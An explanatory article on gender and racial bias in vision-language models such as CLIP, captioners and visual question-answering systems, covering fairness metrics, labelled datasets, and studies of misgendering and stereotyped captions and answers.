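# Gender and racial bias in vision-language models, and why debiasing gains fail to carry over to new data

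## What vision-language models do and how their bias is measured

Vision-language models are AI systems that process images and text together. People use them to search photo collections by typed phrase, describe images for people who are blind or have low vision, and answer questions about photos. Developers train them largely on pictures and captions from the web, and the models reproduce the imbalances in that material. They make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, and they associate jobs, traits and objects with people based only on gender or skin colour. Researchers have proposed many debiasing methods, which change a model or its data and aim to reduce these errors and associations. The methods usually work on the dataset they were developed for, but much of the gain often disappears on other kinds of images, other tasks or other measures.

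### From matching pictures to writing about them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model from OpenAI, is the usual starting point for this research. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding live in the same space. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, describe the procedure: training pushes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and drives the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. What comes out at the end is a score for how well a text and an image match:

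score(text, image) = cos(text embedding, image embedding)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photograph without further training, a user encodes "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor" and picks the phrase with the higher cosine to the photograph. To search a collection, the user encodes one phrase and ranks every image by its cosine to that phrase. Systems that work this way are called CLIP-style models. Either encoder can be biased. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that CLIP's text embeddings place "nurse" unusually close to "female" and "doctor" unusually close to "male", even before any image is involved.

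A CLIP-style model cannot write sentences, so developers attach a language model to it. In ClipCap, a captioner that appears often in fairness research, a small network converts the CLIP embedding of an image into input for the language model GPT-2, which then writes the caption. Systems that answer questions or converse about a picture usually work the same way but also take the user's words as input. Captioners and chat models are both generative vision-language models because they output text about an image.

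Because many of these systems contain a CLIP-style encoder, a flaw in one encoder could appear in dozens of products. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility bias transfer. Experiments are needed to show whether it happens, because developers train a captioner or chat model further after adopting the encoder.

### Two meanings of bias

A hospital that uses CLIP to search its photo archive for nurses will probably miss a larger share of its male nurses than of its female ones. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on *FACET*, a benchmark of photographs of people at work and at leisure, and found that it recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when annotators perceived them as female. It recognised gardeners 16.4 points more often when annotators perceived them as male. Both are performance gaps, which are differences between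 groups in how often the model is right.

Suppose someone searches a collection of face photos, half of women and half of men, for "a photo of a doctor" and gets mostly men. A face alone doesn't show whether someone practises medicine, so the search has no correct answer. The results reveal a stereotyped association, a link between a group and a job, trait or object that the image does not support. Such associations can override what is plainly in the picture. Ramos and colleagues cite a finding by Abeba Birhane and co-workers that CLIP matched images of female astronauts more closely with a caption about "a smiling housewife" than with one about an astronaut.

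Reducing one of the two faults does not necessarily reduce the other. The Equalizer, an early debiasing method for captioners, forced the model to choose gender words such as "man" and "woman" from visual evidence of the person. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) found that it had strengthened gender bias in the other words of the captions.

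Equal performance across groups can also conflict with equal representation in the results. Suppose an archive has photographs of 90 female nurses and 10 male nurses, and a search finds 80% of each group. There is no performance gap, but the results contain 72 women and 8 men. If the results must contain equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses, they can include at most 10 of each. The search would then find every male nurse but only one in nine of the female nurses. Ali and colleagues conclude that no system can satisfy all the fairness measures at once, since the right one depends on the purpose of the task. A picture editor choosing images for a recruitment brochure might want equal numbers of women and men, while an archivist using the same query might want every nurse.

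### MaxSkew and the equal-opportunity gap

MaxSkew comes from recruitment software. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it to check the ranked lists of candidates that LinkedIn shows to recruiters. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, then applied it to CLIP-style models. The tester enters a query that mentions no group, keeps the k highest-scoring images, and compares each group's share of them with a target share:

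MaxSkew@k = the maximum, over all groups g, of ln(share of g in the top k ÷ target share of g)

If a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and 62% of the top 1,000 images for "a photo of a doctor" show men, the skew is ln(0.62/0.50) = 0.215 for men and ln(0.38/0.50) = −0.274 for women. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.215. A score of 0 means that no group is over-represented. With equal targets, the maximum score is ln 2 (about 0.69) for two groups and ln 7 (about 1.95) for seven, so a score of 0.6 is milder for seven race groups than for two gender groups. MaxSkew doesn't show which group is over-represented, since 62% women would also give 0.215.

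Berg and colleagues used phrases containing adjectives such as "good", "evil", "smart" and "dumb", and averaged the result over many phrases. They had first tried an adapted word-association test from psychology, but abandoned it because its results varied with the model's architecture, the dataset and small changes in wording. On the FairFace collection of faces, they measured gender MaxSkew between 0.185 and 0.233 for four sizes of OpenAI's CLIP. The upper figure means about 63% of the top 1,000 images were of one gender.

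These scores are hard to compare between papers. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.138 for the CLIP version with the image encoder ViT-B/32, while Berg and colleagues report 0.185 for the same version on the same FairFace validation set, presumably because their prompts differ. The target share varies too. Geyik and colleagues leave it open, so that a company can enter a legal quota or the make-up of its applicants. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) sets it to an equal share for every group, while Ramos and colleagues set it to each group's share of the image pool. These last two rules agree only when the pool is balanced. If it has three times as many men as women, the target for women is half under the first rule and a quarter under the second, and it is disputed which rule is fair.

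For performance gaps there is a measure with a firmer footing, since it requires true answers. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of true cases that the model recognises:

equal-opportunity gap = the maximum, over all pairs of groups g and h, of | P(model answers yes | true answer is yes, group g) − P(model answers yes | true answer is yes, group h) |

If a model recognises 80 of 100 female nurses and 67 of 100 male nurses, the gap is 13 points. Gustafson and colleagues use the same subtraction for their FACET figures but keep the sign, which shows which group the model recognises less often. The gap doesn't count false alarms, so a model that labelled everyone a nurse would score a perfect 0. Researchers therefore report the gap alongside ordinary accuracy.

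### Bias amplification and LIC

The two measures above describe a model's output on its own. Others compare the output with the training data, to separate the bias that a model inherited from the bias that it added. The standard formula for bias amplification starts by counting how often each group g appears together with each label l, such as "cooking" or "skateboard", and turning the count into a share:

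b(g, l) = count of g with l ÷ count of all groups with l

The tester computes this once from the training labels, giving b, and once from the model's predictions, giving b′. Amplification is the growth in the share, averaged over the number of labels L:

bias amplification = (1/L) × the sum of [b′(g, l) − b(g, l)] over every pair where b(g, l) is more than 1 ÷ the number of groups

If women appear in 70% of the training images labeled "cooking" and in 80% of the images that the model labels "cooking", that label adds 0.10 to the sum. A positive total means that gender and labels are more strongly linked in the model's output than in its training data.

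Hirota and colleagues found a weakness in the formula's cut-off of one half. COCO, a widely used collection of images of everyday scenes, shows 2.25 times as many men as women, so about 69% of the people are men. An object that appears with men 60% of the time is therefore less associated with men than the dataset as a whole, but the formula counts it as a male object because 60% is more than half. A later variant, directional bias amplification, compares how often a group and an object appear together with how often they would by chance, given the size of the group. It also measures separately whether the person's group influences the predicted object and whether the object influences the predicted group.

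Captions pose a harder problem, because "is cooking" and "is making dinner" are different strings with one meaning. Hirota and colleagues proposed a measure called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) to get round it. They first mask every word that gives the gender away, so that a caption about a woman cooking no longer contains "woman" or "her". They then train one text classifier to guess the depicted person's gender from human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions. If the wording carried no bias, neither classifier would beat chance. Each set of captions receives a leakage score, and LIC is the difference:

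leakage = the average over all captions of (classifier's confidence × 1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong)

LIC = leakage of the model's captions − leakage of the human captions

People use a richer vocabulary than captioning models do. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers replace any word in the human captions that the model never produces with a placeholder before they train the classifier on those captions.

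LIC measures only the bias a model adds to that of human captions, so heavily biased captions can still have a low LIC. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) tested a captioner called OFA. It multiplied scores by 100, so a leakage of 50 is unbiased when there are two groups. OFA's captions had a gender leakage of 74.7 but an LIC of only 2.0, because the human captions already leaked almost as much. The leakage score has a margin of 3.7 points, which is larger than the LIC. On skin tone, OFA's LIC was −2.4, meaning its captions were less biased than the human ones, but their leakage of 60.6 was still well above 50.

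LIC does not measure whether a caption names the right gender, because gender words are masked. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) therefore reports a separate error rate for captions that misstate gender.

### The test images and the people who labelled them

All these measures need images with group labels, and most debiasing research relies on a few datasets. Three of them contain little besides faces, while the others show people in their surroundings.

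| Dataset | Kind of image | Size | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Cropped faces, mostly from Flickr | 108,501 faces | Gender, age, seven race groups |
| UTKFace | Cropped faces from the web and older face datasets | About 20,000 faces | Gender, age, five race groups |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces | About 200,000 faces | Gender, age |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | 28,315 labelled people in 15,762 images | Gender, skin tone |
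| FACET | Scenes with people in 52 occupations and pastimes | About 50,000 people in 32,000 images | Gender presentation, age, skin tone |
| PHASE | Web images with their captions | 35,347 labelled people in 18,889 images | Gender, age, skin tone, ethnicity |

FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) is the dominant dataset in bias research on CLIP-style models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses 10,954 of its cropped faces, as earlier papers did. Researchers favor FairFace for its racial balance. Kärkkäinen and Joo built it because existing face collections consisted mostly of white people, and they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. The CelebA face dataset has no race labels, and some of its other tags, such as "attractive", are matters of taste.

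The people pictured in these collections did not label themselves. For FairFace, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each face, and the face received the label that at least two of them chose. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on those labels and rechecked by hand every face where the model's prediction differed from the label. For UTKFace, an algorithm first estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator then checked the estimates, according to AICIP, the group that distributes the dataset.

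The COCO labels come from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), which also used Mechanical Turk. Earlier studies had inferred gender from whether a caption contained "man" or "woman". Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that nearly a third of the 5,413 images labelled from captions had no single reliable gender label, for instance because the person was too small. Their annotators were 77% white and 63% male. Pairs of annotators from different groups disagreed about as often as pairs from the same group, which is some evidence that the annotators' backgrounds did not drive the labels.

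For PHASE, Garcia and colleagues showed annotators only the cropped person when asking about age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so that the surroundings would not suggest an answer. Agreement among annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for the six-step skin-tone scale. Performance gaps between ethnic groups are therefore based on much less reliable labels than gaps between men and women. FACET argues that nobody can determine gender from an image alone, so it asked trained annotators in six countries, including Colombia and Taiwan, about perceived gender presentation.

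A debiasing method that balances FairFace's seven race groups can't be tested on those same groups in COCO or FACET, which record skin tone, and Gustafson and colleagues warn against treating skin tone as a proxy for race. The scene collections are also unbalanced. Only 226 of the 15,762 COCO images show darker-skinned women, too few to tell us much about how a model treats them in any particular activity.

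### Distribution shift

Every debiasing method starts from a source dataset. Distribution shift is any difference between that dataset and the data the method is later used on. The clearest example here is the move from cropped faces to street scenes. In a FairFace image, the face fills the frame, and the model has little to go on besides features, hair and expression. In a street photograph, the same person may be small in the frame and half turned away, among shopfronts and vehicles, wearing a uniform or holding a tool. Any of these details can raise or lower the image's match with "a photo of a doctor". Han and colleagues suggest that distance, low resolution and obstruction weaken the fine facial cues to age in FACET's pictures, while clothing and hairstyle still indicate gender.

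The scores therefore differ between datasets even when the model is the same. Han and colleagues measured gender MaxSkew for the original CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and obtained 0.114 on UTKFace, 0.218 on FairFace and 0.478 on FACET. Part of the rise on FACET may come from its gender imbalance. It contains about 33,000 people whom annotators perceived as more stereotypically male and about 10,000 whom they perceived as more stereotypically female, so a search that picked from them at random would score about 0.43 against an equal-share target. FACET also differs from FairFace in showing scenes rather than faces, and the MaxSkew score alone cannot separate the effect of the kind of picture from the effect of the imbalance.

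A shift can also occur within a single dataset. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP-style models on PHASE, this time by how evenly they retrieved the right caption for different groups, then repeated the comparison on clusters of similar images, such as sports or music. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole dataset had the highest on pictures with guitars.

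## How captioning models misdescribe gender and ethnicity

A captioning model that describes a woman as "a man riding a snowboard" has usually given too little weight to her appearance. It also relies on how often "man" occurs in its training captions and which objects appear with men. If the woman is small in the frame or hidden under a helmet and goggles, these patterns can outweigh the limited visual evidence of her gender.

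### The odds behind a wrong word

Most captioners write one word at a time. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the image and the words so far, and it usually outputs the likeliest. After "a", in a picture of one person, the main candidates are "man", "woman" and neutral words such as "person". Bayes' rule gives the odds between "man" and "woman":

odds of man to woman = starting odds × context ratio × appearance ratio

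A captioning model's baseline odds of describing a person as a man or a woman come from its training captions. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) sorted COCO's 2017 training images by the gender words in their captions and counted 30,541 images of men and 11,781 of women, or about 2.6 to 1.

The context ratio is how many times more common the surroundings are in pictures of men than in pictures of women. If the ratio for snowboards were three, for example, the odds would be 7.8 to 1, an 89% chance of "man", before taking the person's appearance into account. Real objects come close to that ratio. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) found that 90% of COCO's surfboard images show only men, which gives odds of 9 to 1, roughly three times the starting odds.

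The appearance ratio is how much better the person's visible appearance fits a man than a woman. If a clear view of a face fits a woman 100 times better, the odds of "man" fall to 0.078 to 1, and the captioner writes "woman". If the image shows only a distant figure in goggles with some long hair visible, the appearance might fit a woman only three times better. The odds are then 2.6 to 1 in favour of "man", even though the person's appearance suggests a woman.

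A captioning model amplifies bias when it always outputs the most likely word. If the odds that a picture shows a man rather than a woman are 2.6 to 1, about 72 of 100 similar pictures show men and 28 show women, but the model writes "man" for all 100.

No captioner carries out this multiplication explicitly, and the formula treats surroundings and appearance as independent, which they aren't quite, since snowboarders, for example, wear helmets. It still predicts that errors should occur when the person is a woman, the training data shows mostly men in that setting, and the picture shows her poorly.

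### Gender errors in early captioners

In *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) measured how often Show and Tell, a standard captioner at the time, named the wrong gender. They took gender labels from COCO's five human captions per image and excluded images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. Gender-neutral words did not count as errors. The captioner named the wrong gender in 12.9% of images. It wrote 27 captions about women for every 100 about men, while the human annotators wrote 47.

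The 12.9% error rate understated the problem because the test images showed about three times as many men as women. On a set of 500 women and 500 men, the error rate rose to 20.3%. In images where at least four annotators had mentioned gender, the captioner wrote "man" for 86.2% of the men and "woman" for only 62.8% of the women. It mistook 5.7% of the men for women, so the overall error rate of 20.3% implies that it described roughly 35% of the women as men.

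Hendricks and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the words "man" and "woman". The hottest point fell on the person only 41% of the time. Heat maps are a rough guide to what a network relies on, but this result fits the view that the word often depends on the person's surroundings.

They also rebalanced the training data to offset the surplus of men. This should have brought the starting odds close to even, but the error rate stayed at 12.9%. One possible reason is that the captioner had already trained on all of COCO before the rebalancing. Another is that rebalancing the totals doesn't break the link between men and particular objects, which would require balancing every combination of object and gender.

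Tang and colleagues built a balanced test set by picking 500 women and 500 men from COCO's usual test images so that nearly every type of object appeared equally often with each. On these images, the captioners they tested got the gender wrong for an average of 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men. The error rate of one captioner, AdapAtt, rose from 5.5% on the ordinary test images to 15.3% on the balanced ones, where it described 26.8% of the women as men. Its caption quality scores were about average for the group, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

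Training captioners for higher quality scores could make them misgender women more often. Tang and colleagues retrained four captioners to maximise CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. In three of them, the share of women described as men rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. Those three also used gender-neutral words less often, presumably because guessing "man" matches the human captions more often than writing "person" does. Better visual information helped, as two captioners that received extra input from an object detector got the gender wrong for only about 9% of women before retraining.

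### What the annotators wrote and what the models added

Some of these errors start with the annotators who wrote the captions. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in the conference version of *Women also Snowboard*, noted that COCO's annotators named a gender even when the picture didn't reveal one, such as by writing "man" for a snowboarder whose features were hidden. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, collected many such cases. For a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three of the five annotators wrote "man" and none wrote "woman". For a figure curled up in a blanket on a bed, three wrote "woman" or "girl".

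Annotators also made plain mistakes. Two of the five annotators who captioned a picture of a woman in a wetsuit, walking a dog along a beach with a surfboard, wrote "man". To see which mistake was more common, Bhargava counted images in which four annotators named one gender and the fifth named the other. The fifth annotator called a woman a man in 77 images and a man a woman in 47, although COCO has far more pictures of men.

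Captions like these train a model to describe an indistinct person on a board or a motorcycle as a man. They also distort tests that take their gender labels from captions. If a model outputs "man" for an obscured snowboarder, the answer counts as correct because an annotator made the same guess.

The models also added errors of their own. Each word in a caption depends on the ones before it, so a gendered word can make certain later words more likely. In COCO's training captions, "suit" follows 433 of the 2,658 occurrences of "a man in a". Bhargava found that a captioner from 2018 wrote "a man in a suit and tie" about people in a bathroom, at a laptop and with a phone, none of whom wore a suit or tie. The same captioner overused stock phrases for couples. About half of the human captions that mentioned one man and one woman joined them in a phrase such as "a man and a woman", and most of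 the rest described them doing different things. The model joined them in 89 of 95 such captions.

### Skin colour and ethnicity

Captions often mention gender but rarely mention ethnicity, so a captioning model has few chances to name the wrong ethnicity, and researchers have to look for differences elsewhere in the description. Zhao and colleagues did this with the 28,315 people they had labelled in COCO. Three workers rated each person's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps and comes from dermatology. The researchers grouped steps 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker, leaving 10,969 images with a clear label. Images of lighter-skinned people outnumbered those of darker-skinned people by about nine to one.

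Researchers trained six captioners on COCO. Three had older designs, and three used the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The researchers first compared caption quality for images of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. To test whether the wording also differed when the scenes were similar, they masked out the people, paired each darker-skinned image with a lighter-skinned one that had a similar background, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, which left 876 images. With the people masked, a classifier could not distinguish the two groups, so differences between their captions should come from the people pictured or from the caption writer.

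| Captions by | CIDEr gap | Sentiment gap | Skin group guessed from meaning | Skin group guessed from vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 1.5 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| FC (older) | −0.8 | 1.0 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Att2in (older) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| DiscCap (older) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| Transformer (newer) | 3.2 | 0.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| AoANet (newer) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
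| Oscar (newer) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 54.0 | 64.4 |

All figures are multiplied by 100. A positive gap means a higher score for lighter-skinned people. The last two columns show how well a classifier could identify a person's group from the caption, where 50 is chance.

The quality gaps are small relative to the overall CIDEr scores, which were above 90 for all four captioners with a clear gap. There was practically no gap in SPICE, which measures whether a caption has the right objects, attributes and relations. The captions were apparently about equally accurate for both groups, but their wording was slightly closer to the human captions when the person had lighter skin.

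Human captions differed more in sentiment and meaning between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people than the models' captions did. Annotators wrote slightly more positively about lighter-skinned people, averaging 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' captions were so neutral in tone that most of this difference disappeared. A classifier could also tell the groups apart fairly well from the meaning of human captions, though these still contained racial terms, which may have helped it. In vocabulary, however, every model's captions differed slightly more between the groups than the human captions did. AoANet, for instance, tended to write "road" in pictures of darker-skinned people and "street" in similar pictures of lighter-skinned people. That difference is harmless, but Zhao and colleagues warn that others might not be, such as the use of "articulate", which has become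 a loaded word when applied to Black people.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the differences were larger in newer captioners than in older ones. Their figures only partly support this. The newer models have a larger CIDEr gap on average (2.7 against 0.8), but mostly because two of the older ones wrote poor captions for everyone. Att2in, an older model, has a larger gap than AoANet, a newer one. The vocabulary averages are 66.1 for the newer models and 63.9 for the older ones, and the ranges overlap. The sentiment gap did not grow.

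The annotators' use of racial terms shows a much clearer pattern. They treated white as the default and rarely mentioned it. They used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, an 18-fold difference. In more than a quarter of cases where they called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race. The training captions also contained racial slurs, along with sexist and homophobic language.

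Five of the six captioners never used a racial term. The sixth, Transformer, produced 14 captions with racial or cultural terms, and for 10 of those images no human annotator had used such a term. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians" and placed a Mexican restaurant in a picture of a farmers' market. Fourteen captions are too few to estimate a rate. None of the captioners repeated the slurs, although all three newer ones produced some offensive language.

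A test that groups people only as lighter- or darker-skinned cannot show whether a captioning model mistakes Korean people for Japanese or describes a Peruvian person as Mexican.

### Current models on clear and unclear pictures

On clear pictures, captioning models now make almost none of the gender errors they made in 2018. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, asked six open generative vision-language models to caption 2,130 COCO images, each showing one person whose gender the annotators had agreed on. Half the images showed women. The table gives results for five of the models. The sixth, Qwen-VL, gave the wrong gender for 1.0% of women and 0.1% of men.

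| Model | Women misnamed | Men misnamed | Gender stated for women | Gender stated for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 82% | 65% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 60% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% | 0.3% | 83% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19% | 23% |

These rates are not strictly comparable with those of 2018, because the older test took its labels from captions and so included people whose gender was hard to make out. Neutral captions count as correct here too, which makes Phi-3.5-vision look better because it mentioned gender in only about a fifth of its captions. But Idefics3 named the gender of 82% of the women and was wrong about fewer than 2% of them. Four of the five models still showed a smaller asymmetry, stating gender more often for women than for men, as COCO's annotators had. Bhargava found that when a picture's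 five annotators otherwise agreed on a gender, one of them used a neutral word in 39% of the pictures of men but only 31% of the pictures of women.

Xiang and colleagues also changed the starting odds directly by putting captioned example pictures in the prompt. After eight examples that showed only men, Phi-3.5-vision misgendered 2.3% of women and 0.4% of men. After eight that showed only women, it misgendered 0.8% of women and 2.9% of men. These effects were small because the pictures were clear. They were much larger in a separate test that made the models choose a gender by completing phrases such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope" for pictures of people at work. With no examples in the prompt, MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, compared with 0.1 points in its COCO captions. Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 13 points higher for men.

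The odds formula predicts the most trouble with unclear pictures. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, made with an image generator. A human annotator discarded any picture that revealed the worker's gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models used gender-neutral language almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male.

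When the researchers asked the same models to guess "male" or "female", the answers were no longer neutral. All four models labelled every firefighter "male", as the formula would predict. But they also labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers "male", although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Context alone cannot explain this, because a hair salon should make "female" more likely. The models behaved more as if "male" were the default for any person they could not make out. When prompted to reason first, one model wrote that people typically associate flower shops with women, but it still labelled the florist "male".

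To look for a cause, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' activations for each image patch with those for gendered words. Associations with men grew stronger from layer to layer, while associations with women peaked in the middle layers and faded before the output. They offer this only as a possible explanation. The images are synthetic, and the faceless figures may have masculine builds that the annotator did not notice. Forcing a model to guess a gender also differs from asking it for a caption. Still, three of the models evidently give neutral descriptions only when a neutral word is available.

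Both studies tested open models rather than the leading commercial ones, and both covered only gender, so they don't show whether current models still invent nationalities as Transformer did.

### Longer descriptions

Captioning models in 2018 wrote about ten words per picture, whereas current models can write a paragraph. Longer captions can include clothes, mood and guesses about what is going on, all of which can carry stereotypes even if the gender word is right. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human captions with three sets of machine-enriched captions for the same images, using LIC to score how much more each set revealed about a person's gender than the human captions did.

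| Captions | Average length in tokens | Share of objects mentioned | Wrong gender | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11 | 42.6% | 0% | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 44.6% | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59.4% | 3.2% | 14.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 61.7% | 2.5% | 17.4 |

The zeros for COCO hold by definition, since its captions are the reference. ShareGPT4V's captions, written by GPT-4 with vision, are four times as long as FuseCap's but have only a slightly higher LIC, so length alone does not seem to explain the score. LIC follows the share of objects mentioned much more closely, although four sets of captions are few to base a trend on.

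A higher LIC doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. A long caption that correctly mentions a dress or a beard also gives away the person's gender, and LIC doesn't distinguish such details from invented ones. But about 21% of the ShareGPT4V captions did mention at least one object that was not in the picture, compared with 3.5% for CapsFusion. How often the ShareGPT4V captions mentioned objects that were present also varied with the person's gender. Averaged over COCO's object types, the rate differed by 25 percentage points between pictures of men and pictures of women, compared with 7 points in the human captions.

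*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined machine-written captions of people in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images with their original texts. Captions of people labelled male contained crime-related words nearly three times as often as captions of people labelled female. These words were rare overall, and some were harmless, such as words that appeared as text in the picture. The study reported no pronounced effect from the captioning model itself, but noted that bias in the model is hard to separate from bias in the images. For example, if the web has more pictures of men being arrested, an accurate captioning model will use more crime-related words for men.

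Developers also train new models on machine-written captions, which can pass on the captions' faults. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained the captioner BLIP separately on each of the four caption sets and tested it on new COCO images. Its LIC was 5.5 after training on the human captions, 14.3 after training on ShareGPT4V's and 17.3 after training on FuseCap's. The last score was higher than that of the FuseCap captions themselves.

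## How question-answering and chat models stereotype the people they see

Visual question answering models answer questions about a picture, such as "What is the woman holding?" Chat models do the same within a longer conversation. Like captioning models, both learn from what people have written about pictures, and people's answers contain stereotypes that the pictures do not support.

### Stereotypes in the training answers

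Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, examined five datasets whose pictures come mainly from COCO. They sorted the questions by gendered words such as "she" and "boy" and found about twice as many questions about men as about women. In VQA 2.0, the standard benchmark at the time, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. Even after adjusting for the larger number of questions about men, the answer is nearly seven times as common for them. "Blonde" makes up about four times as large a share of answers about women as of answers about men.

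Some of this imbalance may reflect who appears in COCO's skateboarding pictures. Other answers could not have come from the picture. Annotators wrote "men", "hair" and "shopping" when asked what two women were talking about. When the question was why a woman was surfing, the recorded answer was "to burn off calories".

Hirota and colleagues read more than 300 samples from each dataset and found stereotyped answers in VQA 2.0, OK-VQA and Visual Genome. In the first two, one person wrote the question and others answered it, so they sometimes got questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. The researchers found no stereotyped answers in GQA, which software generated from lists of the objects in each picture, or in Visual7W, whose makers filtered out unanswerable questions. A few hundred samples could miss rare cases, but the contrast suggests that people fall back on stereotypes when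 they have to answer a question without enough information in the picture.

Questions about race are rare in VQA 2.0. Only 799 of the 658,000 questions in the analysis contain the word "race" or "ethnicity", and some of those concern horse races. In the answers, "White" or "Caucasian" appears 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African", and "Hispanic" is also uncommon. For one picture that shows only the tips of a person's fingers, the recorded answer is "White". Every broad group appears, but a model gets few examples of some of them. The answers also reflect an American point of view. About 65% of the nationalities that annotators gave for Black people were American, partly because many annotators wrote "African American".

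### Answering from the question alone

A model trained on such data can often guess the answer without using the picture. In VQA 1.0, the predecessor of VQA 2.0, a model that always answered "tennis" to questions beginning "what sport" would be right 41% of the time. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error rate, and it is easier to learn to associate "what sport" with "tennis" than to learn what dozens of sports look like.

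The same shortcut can carry gender stereotypes, because a question such as "What is the man doing?" already states the person's gender. In VQA 2.0, "skateboarding" is the answer to about 128 of every 10,000 questions about men and 19 of every 10,000 about women. A model that learned these rates would favour "skateboarding" more strongly after reading "man" than "woman", especially if the picture was unclear. Hirota and colleagues analysed datasets, not trained models, so their counts don't establish that any model learned this pattern.

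Xiang and colleagues replaced words such as "man" with "person" in 2,112 test questions, half of them about pictures of women, so that the wording would not reveal gender. MiniCPM-o's error rate was 0.3 points higher for women than for men, while Qwen3-VL's was 1.6 points higher for men and Phi-3.5-vision's was 6.4 points higher for men. The researchers did not report results for the same questions with the gendered words left in, so it is unknown how many errors come from models relying on those words.

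Changing the form of a question can reverse a performance gap between men and women. In *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine generative vision-language models on 5,481 FACET photographs, each showing one person from one of 13 occupations and pastimes. When GPT-4o had to pick a label from a list of 52, it recognised the occupation or pastime of 71% of the men and 74% of the women. When it had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to a question such as whether there was a nurse in the image, the figures were 81% for men and 70% for women. Eight of the nine models went from recognising women slightly more often to recognising men more often.

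Skin tone gaps also depended on the format. GPT-4o recognised 75% of lighter-skinned people and 62% of darker-skinned people with the list, but 78% and 77% with the yes-or-no question. Both tests used the same photographs, so a developer's conclusion about whom the model disadvantages would depend on which format they used.

### Counterfactual images

Ordinary photographs of women and men also differ in clothing, pose and background, all of which can affect a model's answers. Counterfactual images hold these fixed and change only the person's perceived group. If a model guesses a salary of $60,000 for one version of a picture and $50,000 for the other, the change in the person must have caused the difference. An image generator can produce both versions from scratch, but its pictures may contain stereotypes of their own and may not resemble the photographs people upload.

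In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs instead. They collected eight pictures for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They then used a Google image editor to alter each face to match every combination of five races and two genders, producing 480 images. The average change was about six times as large inside the face as outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images they checked. The control was imperfect because the editor could adjust hair, and about 12% of the images differed in facial expression from most other versions of the same photograph.

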